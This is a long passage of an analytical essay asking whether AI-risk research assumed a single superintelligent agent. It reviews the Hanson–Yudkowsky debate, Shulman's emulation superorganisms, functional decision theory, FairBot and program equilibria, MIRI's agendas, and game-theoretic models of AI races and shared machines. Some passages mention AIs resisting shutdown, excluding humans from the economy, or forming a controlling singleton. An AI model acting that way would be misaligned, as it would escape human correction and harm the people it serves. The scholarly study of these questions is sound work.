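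| New discoveries | Leading projects keep them secret | Inventors earn more by selling them |
| A lead of seven days | Grows until the leader can stop its rivals | Shrinks as the others catch up |
| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky leaned toward the first column, which he said was why he usually wrote in the singular. He leaned that way mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be so large that a small lead would become decisive and, to a lesser degree, because AI designs seemed to him so incompatible. Hanson had shifted his view on incompatibility, with some help from the example of chess programs, which improved faster once their makers began to publish the code. He no longer found the second column "completely unthinkable".

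His choice of a single machine was therefore a forecast about growth, which he stated openly and was willing to revise. It did not follow from the definition of optimization power. Habit probably contributed too. He complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that resembled cheap human workers, and that Hanson never opened one to see what would happen if someone redesigned it. He then admitted to the opposite habit, saying that he didn't spend much time thinking about more than one box at a time. Each man was working on the part of the problem that his training had taught him to notice.

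Hanson readily raised institutional questions. He listed factors that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead, including information leaks, shared standards and antitrust law, all of which can narrow the gap. He suggested that AI developers buy stakes in rival projects, so that losing the race would matter less. He also asked whether the main worry about AI was how the winners of such a race would treat the losers or whether the machines would obey their makers, and Yudkowsky answered that it was the second.

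He then described humanity's task as a mathematical challenge "stripped of all social aspects", but immediately added that the mathematics was not the only part of the problem. He focused on it because nobody knew how to do it, and he thought that even well-meaning developers would be helpless without it. One can disagree with this reason for setting institutions aside without assuming that he overlooked them.

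Yudkowsky also didn't think that people would be safe if growth spread through an economy. AIs might trade improvements with one another, but a human brain couldn't install any of them. He argued that the machines could easily agree to exclude such slow and useless partners from the system. Hanson replied that the machines would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that destroying humanity without putting those institutions at risk would be hard. Although Yudkowsky is best known for the single-agent picture, he took a full part in this debate about many agents and the rules between them.

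By late 2026 neither man's forecast had proved clearly right. Yudkowsky had thought it less likely that programmers would bring an AI to human level before it could redesign itself, and said that this outcome would count against him to some degree. The loop at Anthropic looks much like that case, because it still depends on people for goals and review. But its thousands of agents run copies of one model and share whatever that model has learned, which is the advantage over human groups that Yudkowsky expected machines to have. The firm as a whole does the optimizing, and one part of it, the model, can be copied.

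### Shulman's superorganisms

The Singularity Institute itself published Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers how copying might affect groups of emulations. An emulation is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

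A superorganism of emulations would have great advantages at work because its members, unlike most emulations, would not object to being copied, experimented on and deleted. If a translator's emulation was at its best at nine in the morning, her employer could save that state, start a fresh copy for every short job and delete each copy when it finished, so that a rested translator did all the work. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

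Shulman thought some people would be willing to be deleted and replaced with the previous night's copy. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might regard the replacement as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a country.

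Competition would favor superorganisms. Cheap copying would push wages down until they barely covered the computers that emulations run on. A group with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that cared about their own survival could no longer afford to run. A country that forbade this would fall behind countries that did not. Superorganisms would also be formidable in war. Ordinary citizens would be horrified by a surprise attack that destroyed the enemy but also killed 90% of their own population, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had new hardware.

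The argument assumes fierce competition and copies that remain loyal until someone deletes them, and either assumption could fail. Still, the danger it describes comes from institutional dynamics, because markets and rival states select the kind of agent that survives. That makes it an exception to the usual story, in which a programmer writes down the wrong goal and a single machine improves itself.

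But the emulations that survive behave much like one agent. They share stable values, and a ruler could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of one trusted person, replacing each copy before its opinions could drift. Shulman concluded that emulations would make a singleton easier to form. He thought this was dangerous because the singleton might have objectionable values, but also beneficial because it could stop competition from forcing everyone to accept risky changes to their own minds.

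The singleton could begin as a treaty. Two states that distrust each other could staff joint inspection teams with copied emulations from both governments. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, and the states would regularly restore them to an earlier saved version, to keep the inspectors from passing secrets to their own governments. More states could join on the same terms until the arrangement covered the world. Shulman thought that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and that people might do best by choosing and testing the first emulations carefully.

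## Did research on decision theory concern only one agent?

A machine that can rewrite itself may become very capable, as Yudkowsky expected, but it may also lose its goal in the process. Suppose its makers gave it the right goal, and each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving that goal intact. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that it is still intact is about 37%.

This worry was a major reason for MIRI's interest in decision theory. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short profile, mentions Yudkowsky's interest in a "reflective decision theory" for agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code". A theory is reflective in this sense if an agent can apply it to its own way of making decisions. The project therefore started with one machine and its future versions, but many of the problems its researchers later studied involve other agents.

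### Trusting a smarter successor

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why safe rewriting is difficult. An agent can't work out in advance everything its successor will do, because a successor it could predict that well would be no smarter than the agent. So it has to trust the successor in general terms, without knowing each action it will take.

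A cautious agent might want a mathematical proof that its successor's conclusions will be true. It would like to reason that the successor uses the same logic as itself and that this logic is sound. But Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that a consistent formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system can't use it to prove that a successor relying on the same system will reach only true conclusions. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. *So You Want to Save the World*, an overview of open problems, reports Yudkowsky's view that existing decision theories have difficulty with this problem.

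Even ordinary choices turned out to be hard to describe, because expected-utility theory doesn't specify how an agent should work out what would happen if it acted differently.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about this, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a woman stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. Before going away, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the woman to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

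Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If the woman takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so she can expect $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 1% chance that box B is full, so she can expect $11,000, and the theory therefore recommends taking only box B.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Nothing the woman does now can change what is in box B. Whether it is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so she takes both. The predictor nearly always foresees this, so she usually gets only $1,000.

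Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other systems can compute too. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. In the same way, the woman's reasoning and the predictor's model of it tend to give the same answer. She therefore considers which answer would lead to the best result if both gave it, and takes only box B.

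Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish functional decision theory from evidential decision theory with an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Under the standard evidential theory, people should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. People who enjoy smoking should smoke under the functional theory, because the lesion does not contain a model of their reasoning.

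| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both boxes | Smoke | Defect |
| Evidential | Take only box B | Don't smoke | Cooperate |
| Functional | Take only box B | Smoke | Cooperate |

Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards an action, whatever reasoning led to it. This is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because causal theorists already agree that people who take one box end up richer. They still deny that it is rational to leave $1,000 behind once the money is in place. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report by a specialist in the subject, rejects functional decision theory and explains why academic philosophers have been hard to persuade.

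The puzzle matters for self-rewriting machines because a causal agent might not want to remain one. Yudkowsky (2010) argued this in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which presents an earlier version of the functional theory. If the agent knows that the predictor will examine it tomorrow, it has a reason to turn itself today into an agent that takes only box B, because the change will cause the predictor to fill the box, but it has no such reason if the predictor examined it yesterday. What a machine turns itself into may therefore depend on the theory it starts with and on when it can change.

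*Reflective Decision Theory*, a LessWrong article, concludes that a machine can preserve friendly values only if people have a decision theory that stays consistent under such changes. Wei Dai, another contributor to this research, doubts in *on the purposes of decision theory research* that people will solve decision theory definitively. He wants any potentially superintelligent AI to be able to find and fix the flaws in its own decision theory.

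### Twins, voters and card players

Newcomb's problem includes a second agent, the predictor, but she has no payoffs and no stated reason for giving away so much money. In the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, both players have payoffs. The twins reason in exactly the same way but can't communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

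The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A causal agent defects and a functional agent cooperates, for the same reasons as before.

Causal and functional decision theory disagree only when something else predicts the agent or reasons as it does, so most of what is new in the functional theory concerns other agents. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it works equally well for one agent or many, and that agents who follow it resist blackmail and form voting coalitions. For example, a voter who knows that ten thousand others reason as she does can treat all those votes as depending on the same decision. An election is an institution, but the voters in this example act under its existing rules and don't try to change them.

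*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which the players want different things. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that it is high. He does best by giving his honest estimate, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

If Alice shows only low cards, Bob will realize that any hidden card is high. She loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, for an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always puts the probability that it is high at one half, and she loses only 25 cents. But whenever she holds a low card, she is tempted to show it and lose nothing. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, she does what she would have committed to before she saw the card, so she keeps it hidden.

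### Programs that read each other's code

Some research on decision theory concerned several agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which was developed at a MIRI workshop, studies programs that play the game once, after reading each other's code.

One solution, dating from the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. This makes the pair a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, even though mutual cooperation is not one in the original game. Moshe Tennenholtz named this situation a program equilibrium. But it is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect, as Andrew Critch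 pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It uses proof because two programs can't predict each other by each running the other's code. When FairBot plays its own copy, perhaps each finds a proof because the other does and both cooperate, or perhaps neither finds one and both defect.

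Löb's theorem, from 1955, settles the question. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement. The argument for two FairBots follows.

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose this statement is provable. Then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates.
3. Therefore, if the statement is provable, it is true. The formal system can establish this from the two programs' code.
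4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable.
5. Each program finds a proof, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The two programs need not be identical and can even be written in different programming languages. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as the arithmetic it relies on is sound. A practical version can only search proofs up to a certain length, but the result still holds if that limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof.

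Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was too generous because it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
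| An exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same program written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues warn readers who may find it nasty to exploit a trusting opponent against thinking of every opponent as a person. They imagine someone with a cold who considers going out and infecting friends, to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. They write that the world does not come with "conveniently labeled 'agents'", and that things from viruses to governments can seem to pursue goals.

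No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. How well a program does therefore depends on which other programs it faces.

### What the programs lack

These programs are much simpler than people in institutions. A landlord and a tenant who disagree about a deposit, for example, may have known each other for two years, and either can ask around about the other's past. They have different roles and unequal power, since the landlord owns six flats and the tenant needs somewhere to sleep on Monday. A tribunal can order the landlord to pay, and if landlords keep losing such cases, they may campaign for a different law.

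Two FairBots meet once, with the same options and payoffs. No court can punish a defector, and neither program can change the rules. Unlike the landlord and tenant, each has perfect knowledge of how the other makes decisions. But in practice, such knowledge would probably require an institution. If a company showed a rival the code of its trading program, the rival would need to know that the company was actually running that code. The rival might send an inspector to check, but it would then have to trust the inspector.

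Barasz and colleagues acknowledged these limits, calling the setup "notably artificial", above all because the programs exchange code with perfect reliability. They thought governments and corporations might resemble their agents more than individual people do, but didn't consider it straightforward to apply the results to these institutions.

They also left open what happens with more than two players. Suppose three programs can divide $300 if at least two of them agree on the shares, and otherwise get nothing. The first two might agree to take $150 each. The third can then offer the first $200 and keep $100, after which the second can offer the third $200 and keep $100. For every split, some pair could do better with a different one, and the programs can't work out where to stop by reading one another's code. Parliaments have this problem when parties form a government, and they manage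 it with rules about who may propose a coalition and by when.

According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version of the FairBot paper appeared at a 2014 workshop on interaction between agents, so its audience included specialists in the subject. The note also cites a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on programs that read each other's code. That paper's title includes the phrase "institution designs", so researchers were at least using the term "institution" by then.

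### MIRI's open problems

The papers on Newcomb's problem and FairBot might be unusual, so the problems MIRI chose for its wider program are a useful check. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which later became known as "agent foundations". The agenda aims for an agent that reliably pursues its goal, has a good goal, and lets its programmers correct mistakes.

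*Embedded Agency* reorganizes much the same problems around two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can imagine every way the game might work, and never has to think about himself. Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI is a good model of Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and may meet copies of herself.

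Emmy can have trouble with even a simple choice. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and has access to its own code. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better. Otherwise it takes the $10. Take the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the program could prove this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, it is provable. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

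Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real AI systems to make this mistake. They see it as a sign that our basic concepts of agency are confused, and they present the research as an intellectual puzzle more than a list of faults to repair. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) continue this work in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they try to prove that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. They use a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

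The 2014 agenda names fifteen problems, and the lists in *Embedded Agency* contain twenty-four. The table sorts them by who else is involved.

| Who else is involved | 2014 agenda | *Embedded Agency* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 9 | Reasoning about mathematics the agent hasn't worked out yet |
| The agent's successors or parts | 2 | 6 | Trusting a smarter version of itself |
| The people who build or run it | 4 | 4 | Letting people correct it |
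| Other agents, including copies | 1 | 5 | Predicting another agent that runs similar code |

The sorting is rough, because some problems would fit in two rows. For instance, a general theory of what would happen if an agent acted differently has to cover both lone agents and twins. Still, about half of the 2014 problems and well over half of the later ones involve more than a single agent and its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* lists extortion and coordination among its problems, as well as the grain of truth problem from game theory.

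The problems this research raises about parts of an agent could also apply to an organization. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent to make money for this. The sub-agent cares only about money and may suggest plans that would wreck the world to get more of it. A charity with an overzealous fundraising department has a milder form of this problem. But Demski and Garrabrant mention organizations only briefly, when they compare building a trustworthy successor to royal succession and to keeping an organization true to its purpose.

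The 2014 agenda comes closest to addressing politics in its discussion of values. Soares and Fallenstein warn that total control over a superintelligent system could put "unprecedented power into the hands of a small few", but then say they will largely leave such questions aside.

Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that were specific to safety, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many researchers were already working on it. Law and economics might have been left out for the same reason, but Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss whether they were.

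MIRI's next agenda did not fill the gap. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the research team would spend about half its time on eight areas of machine learning, all aimed at keeping systems in line with "the interests of the operators". The agenda's central question treats the operators as one party, although a company's managers, customers and regulators may want different things from the same machine.

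MIRI's decision theorists worked seriously on how agents predict, trust and threaten one another, but those agents hardly ever belonged to a society with laws, offices or a history.

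## Do rational-choice tools force a single-agent view of AI risk?

MIRI's decision theorists used part of a larger family of rational-choice tools. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Social choice theory studies ways to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and mechanism design studies how to set rules so that self-interested people produce the result a designer wants. Like expected-utility theory, all three describe people, firms or machines as agents with consistent goals.

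Rational-choice tools might logically require a single-agent view of AI risk, only make that view easier to reach than its alternatives, or have no effect. If they have no effect, the same writers would have imagined one machine whatever mathematics they had learned. The first possibility is the easiest to test, because one consistent use of the tools to describe a danger with many agents would refute it.

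### Tools made for groups

The utility axioms come from a book about interactions between several players. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern set out to explain trade between two or more people, rivalry among a few large sellers, and free competition. They thought games of strategy, which von Neumann had written about in 1928, were the right tool. Utility was a side issue, and they called their attitude to it "mainly opportunistic". For simplicity, they assumed that everyone in the economy wants money. They needed utilities they could average because a player often does best to choose at random, as a goalkeeper does when facing a penalty.

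The opening chapter of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* contrasts Robinson Crusoe with a person who trades with others. Crusoe has an ordinary maximization problem, since he knows what he wants and what he has, and everything else that affects his results is a natural condition such as the weather. A trader's results also depend on other traders, who are trying to maximize something else and are guessing what he will do. The original theory therefore treated the lone agent as the special case, but writers on AI danger have mostly borrowed that part of it.

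In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow used agents with consistent preferences to show how little a group may resemble one of its members. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Suppose the group must prefer X to Y whenever everyone does, and its choice between X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet both requirements make one person a dictator.

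For example, five companies might choose a site for a shared data center by giving two points to each company's first choice and one to its second. Three of them rank Arizona first, Brazil second and Canada third. The other two rank Brazil first, Canada second and Arizona third. Brazil wins by seven points to Arizona's six. If those two companies move Canada to the bottom of their lists, Arizona wins by eight to seven, although no company has changed which of Arizona and Brazil it prefers. So if the two companies really like Canada least, they have a reason to rank it second anyway, because then Brazil wins.

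Mechanism design deals with temptations like this. Suppose two companies want the same block of computing time, which is worth $10 million to one and $7 million to the other. In an ordinary sealed auction, where the winner pays its own bid, each would bid less than its true value and might misjudge how much less. If the winner instead pays the loser's bid, each does best to bid its true value. The first company then wins and pays $7 million. Bidding less would not lower its price and might lose it the block, while bidding more than $10 million could only help it win at a price above what the block is worth to it.

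The part of economics closest to AI alignment is principal–agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different goals and whom she can't watch closely. Suppose a careful safety inspection costs an inspector $30,000 in time and finds a fault 60% of the time, while a careless one costs nothing and finds a fault 10% of the time. A bonus of more than $60,000 per genuine fault makes care worthwhile, because care raises the inspector's chance of earning it by 50 percentage points, which adds more than $30,000 to expected pay.

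*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies this theory to AI. Economists usually take the agent's goals as given and look for incentives, whereas the makers of an AI system can try to choose its goals. Korinek and Balwit think the two problems are more alike than they appear. An employer who can't remove a worker's dislike of hard work has to work around it, as a programmer does with old software. But parents and military leaders do try to instill goals.

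Korinek and Balwit also distinguish two kinds of alignment that many writers conflate. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others, and social alignment if it takes account of everybody it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but political polarization rises sharply, and Mark carries on. Since the system is already doing what Mark wants, they look for a remedy in social norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology.

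### A race between teams

Bostrom, who made the paperclip maximizer famous, also used game theory to study AI danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute, model several teams competing to build the first AI:

- Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety.
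- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

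Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, µ is 2, and neither team knows either team's capability. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now face a 1% risk of disaster, which cancels that gain, so both teams stay completely safe. If µ were 1, the same cut would raise the chance of winning by a full point, and the teams would keep cutting until their safety fell to 50%.

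If each team learns its own capability and µ is again 2, a weak team knows that it will rarely win by being careful, and that its lack of precautions will do harm only if it wins. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 would have a 75% chance of causing a disaster if it won. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from zero to one in three.

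If both capabilities are public, the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it led by 0.3 and chose a safety level of 0.4, the rival could overtake it by choosing any level below 0.1, and would, because losing is no better for the rival than a disaster. Making both capabilities public raises the overall risk to five in twelve. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and three others.

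| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When enmity and µ are both low, as in the third row, public information, where teams also know their rivals' capabilities, can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it under private information when skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

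I. J. Good, who also proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer acting alone never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. But in the first row of the table, free evidence leaves both teams worse off on average because each team's rival responds to it, a danger that analyzing a single optimizer could not reveal.

The model is a poor argument for secrecy in general. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require, and suggest that teams could merge, share technology or agree on common aims. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits on AI capabilities would also require laboratories to know more about one another, but they would have an agreement, unlike the teams in the model.

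Rational-choice tools do not force a single-agent view of AI risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race uses expected utility and Nash equilibrium to describe a danger that arises between competing teams. The model still keeps part of the single-agent view, because it assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that only the winner's safety level matters. Many agents compete during the race, but for practical purposes only one remains afterward.

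### Do rational bargainers merge into one agent?

A defender of entailment could accept all this and reply that the teams raced only because they failed to make a deal. More rational ones would cooperate so well that they acted as one agent. The argument goes like this:

1. Rational agents do not pass up a deal that makes some of them better off and none of them worse off.
2. They therefore keep bargaining until no such deal remains. Economists call the result Pareto-optimal.
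3. A Pareto-optimal joint policy maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.
4. Whatever maximizes a weighted sum of utilities is itself an expected-utility maximizer.

If this is right, we can study a single maximizer without missing anything, because a society of capable AIs would become one. Yudkowsky's use of "agency" for well-coordinated groups of machines also suggests that such a group can be treated as a single agent.

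The third step comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which is about ethics and welfare, not machines. Utilitarians hold that we should maximize the sum of everyone's welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the summing for granted, whereas Harsanyi argued for it. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the utility axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is.

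Suppose Ana and Ben share a machine. One outcome gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and the group values it at *a*. Another gives Ben 1 and Ana 0, and the group values it at *b*. An outcome that gives both of them 0 has a group value of 0. A compromise gives each of them one half. A coin toss between the first two outcomes also gives each an expected utility of one half, so both people are indifferent between the toss and the compromise, and the group must be too. The toss is worth half of *a* plus half of *b* to the group, so the compromise is worth the same. Similar reasoning covers other outcomes, and the group's utility is always *a* times Ana's plus *b* times Ben's.

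Harsanyi's method avoids Arrow's dictator partly because it uses how strongly people prefer things as well as how they rank them. But a group might reasonably reject Harsanyi's second assumption. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that groups can care about how they reach a result. If Ana and Ben need the same kidney and the weights are equal, Harsanyi's group is indifferent between giving it to Ana outright and tossing a coin. Most people would consider the coin toss fairer.

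### Owners who disagree about the weather

Harsanyi's theorem also requires Ana and Ben to agree on the probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what happens if they don't. They consider a machine that acts for two owners with different beliefs and wishes, who might be people, companies or states. If its policy is Pareto-optimal, the machine must change the owners' weights after each observation. It multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

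Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. If it rains, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If it stays dry, Ana's weight becomes 0.1 and Ben's becomes 0.9. Two rainy days in a row, with the same forecasts, would raise Ana's weight to almost 0.99.

Ben accepts these terms because he expects dry weather. The arrangement amounts to a bet that both expect to win. Critch and Russell illustrate the benefit with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. Splitting the cake gives each 20, but giving all of it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected utility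 of 27, by their own estimates.

A robot with fixed, equal weights would never do this, because when it sees the cake, it values a split at 20 and giving the whole cake to either person at 15. If Alice's fixed weight were above two-thirds, the robot would give her the whole cake whatever its color. With shifting weights, giving a red cake to Alice is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, which beats a split. So when owners have different beliefs, a machine that serves them well does not maximize one fixed weighted sum of their utilities, and the third step of the argument fails.

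This weakens the entailment claim less than it may seem to, because Critch and Russell also prove that the machine's policy is optimal for a single, unusual decision problem. In that problem, a hidden coin toss at the start determines whether the world works as Alice believes and her wishes count, or works as Bob believes and his wishes count. An agent facing this problem tries to infer how the coin landed. The shared machine can therefore still be one optimizer, even though its goal is no longer a fixed compromise. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) acknowledges that many people would call it an error to combine facts and values in this way.

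The more serious problem arises before the owners have a machine to share, when they have to negotiate how much weight each owner's interests get. Critch points out that a policy of doing whatever the first owner wants, with no regard for the second, is also Pareto-optimal, and that two nations would hardly agree to it. Each owner will compare any offer with what it could get on its own, so each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

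Private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, even when both are perfectly rational. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, whose work Critch recommends as a starting point, proved this in 1983. Suppose a seller and a buyer each privately value a machine at somewhere between nothing and $100,000, with all values equally likely. They should trade whenever the buyer values it more. But even under the best voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25,000 higher, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains. The second step of the argument is therefore false for parties who can hide what they want.

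The parties also have to keep to their deal. After two rainy days, Ben has about a 1% say in what the machine does, and he would like to renegotiate. Critch and Russell note that their scheme helps only if the owners keep honoring the contract after its bets are settled. A court might hold two companies to it, but two rival states may have no such court. The argument was supposed to make institutions unnecessary, but rational parties usually need one to hold them to their agreement if they are to act as one agent.

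Critch worked at both MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley. In his paper with Russell, he gives his main motivation as preventing an arms race between nations that can't agree on how to share a powerful AI.

### One optimum, many equilibria

Rational-choice tools do make it easier to arrive at a single-agent view of AI risk. An expected-utility maximizer choosing from a finite list of actions always has a best one, and if several tie, it loses nothing by picking any of them. A game between several agents, by contrast, may have more than one equilibrium.

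In this example, two laboratories must each decide whether to delay a new model until they have finished testing it. The first number in each cell is the first laboratory's payoff.

| | Second delays | Second rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whether both laboratories delay or both rush, neither gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Each laboratory gets twice as much when both delay, so a single laboratory that controlled both decisions would delay. With two laboratories, delay is the better choice only for one that gives at least a two-thirds probability to the other delaying, and we can't tell from the table whether either does. We would need to know about their past dealings, what they have said to each other and whether either can make a binding promise.

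This helps explain why arguments about one machine can be so short. Omohundro needed only a few sentences to argue that a robot with the goal of playing chess would resist being switched off. A similar argument about ten robots would have to specify who moves first, what each knows and what it expects of the others. Different assumptions about these could reverse the conclusion, as they reversed the order of the risks in the race model.

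Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Critch and Russell say their theorem uses only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra, and they take this as a sign that other easy results on sharing machines remain to be found. The race model took eight pages. If difficulty had been the only obstacle, more of this work would probably have appeared sooner. The ease of analyzing a single machine explains why writers started there better than it explains why so few moved on.

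The tools are not quite neutral, then, but the conclusions a writer draws from them depend a lot on the writer's other assumptions. Economists learn the same axioms, and Hanson and Korinek used them to think about markets and side effects. To reach the single-agent picture, a writer must also assume a fast takeoff, in which one machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can respond. The writer must further assume that the machine will keep its lead and need nobody's cooperation, and that its makers will probably give it the wrong goal.

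### Where the players and rules come from

Game theory can describe many agents and still leave out much of what a historian or sociologist would want to know about them. A game starts with a list of players and what each can do, knows and wants. In the race model, the hostility between teams is a number from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering it, but the model does not explain what makes teams hostile. The prize for finishing first is also fixed in advance, although in practice it would depend on patent law, on who pays for accidents and on whether a government takes over the winning project.

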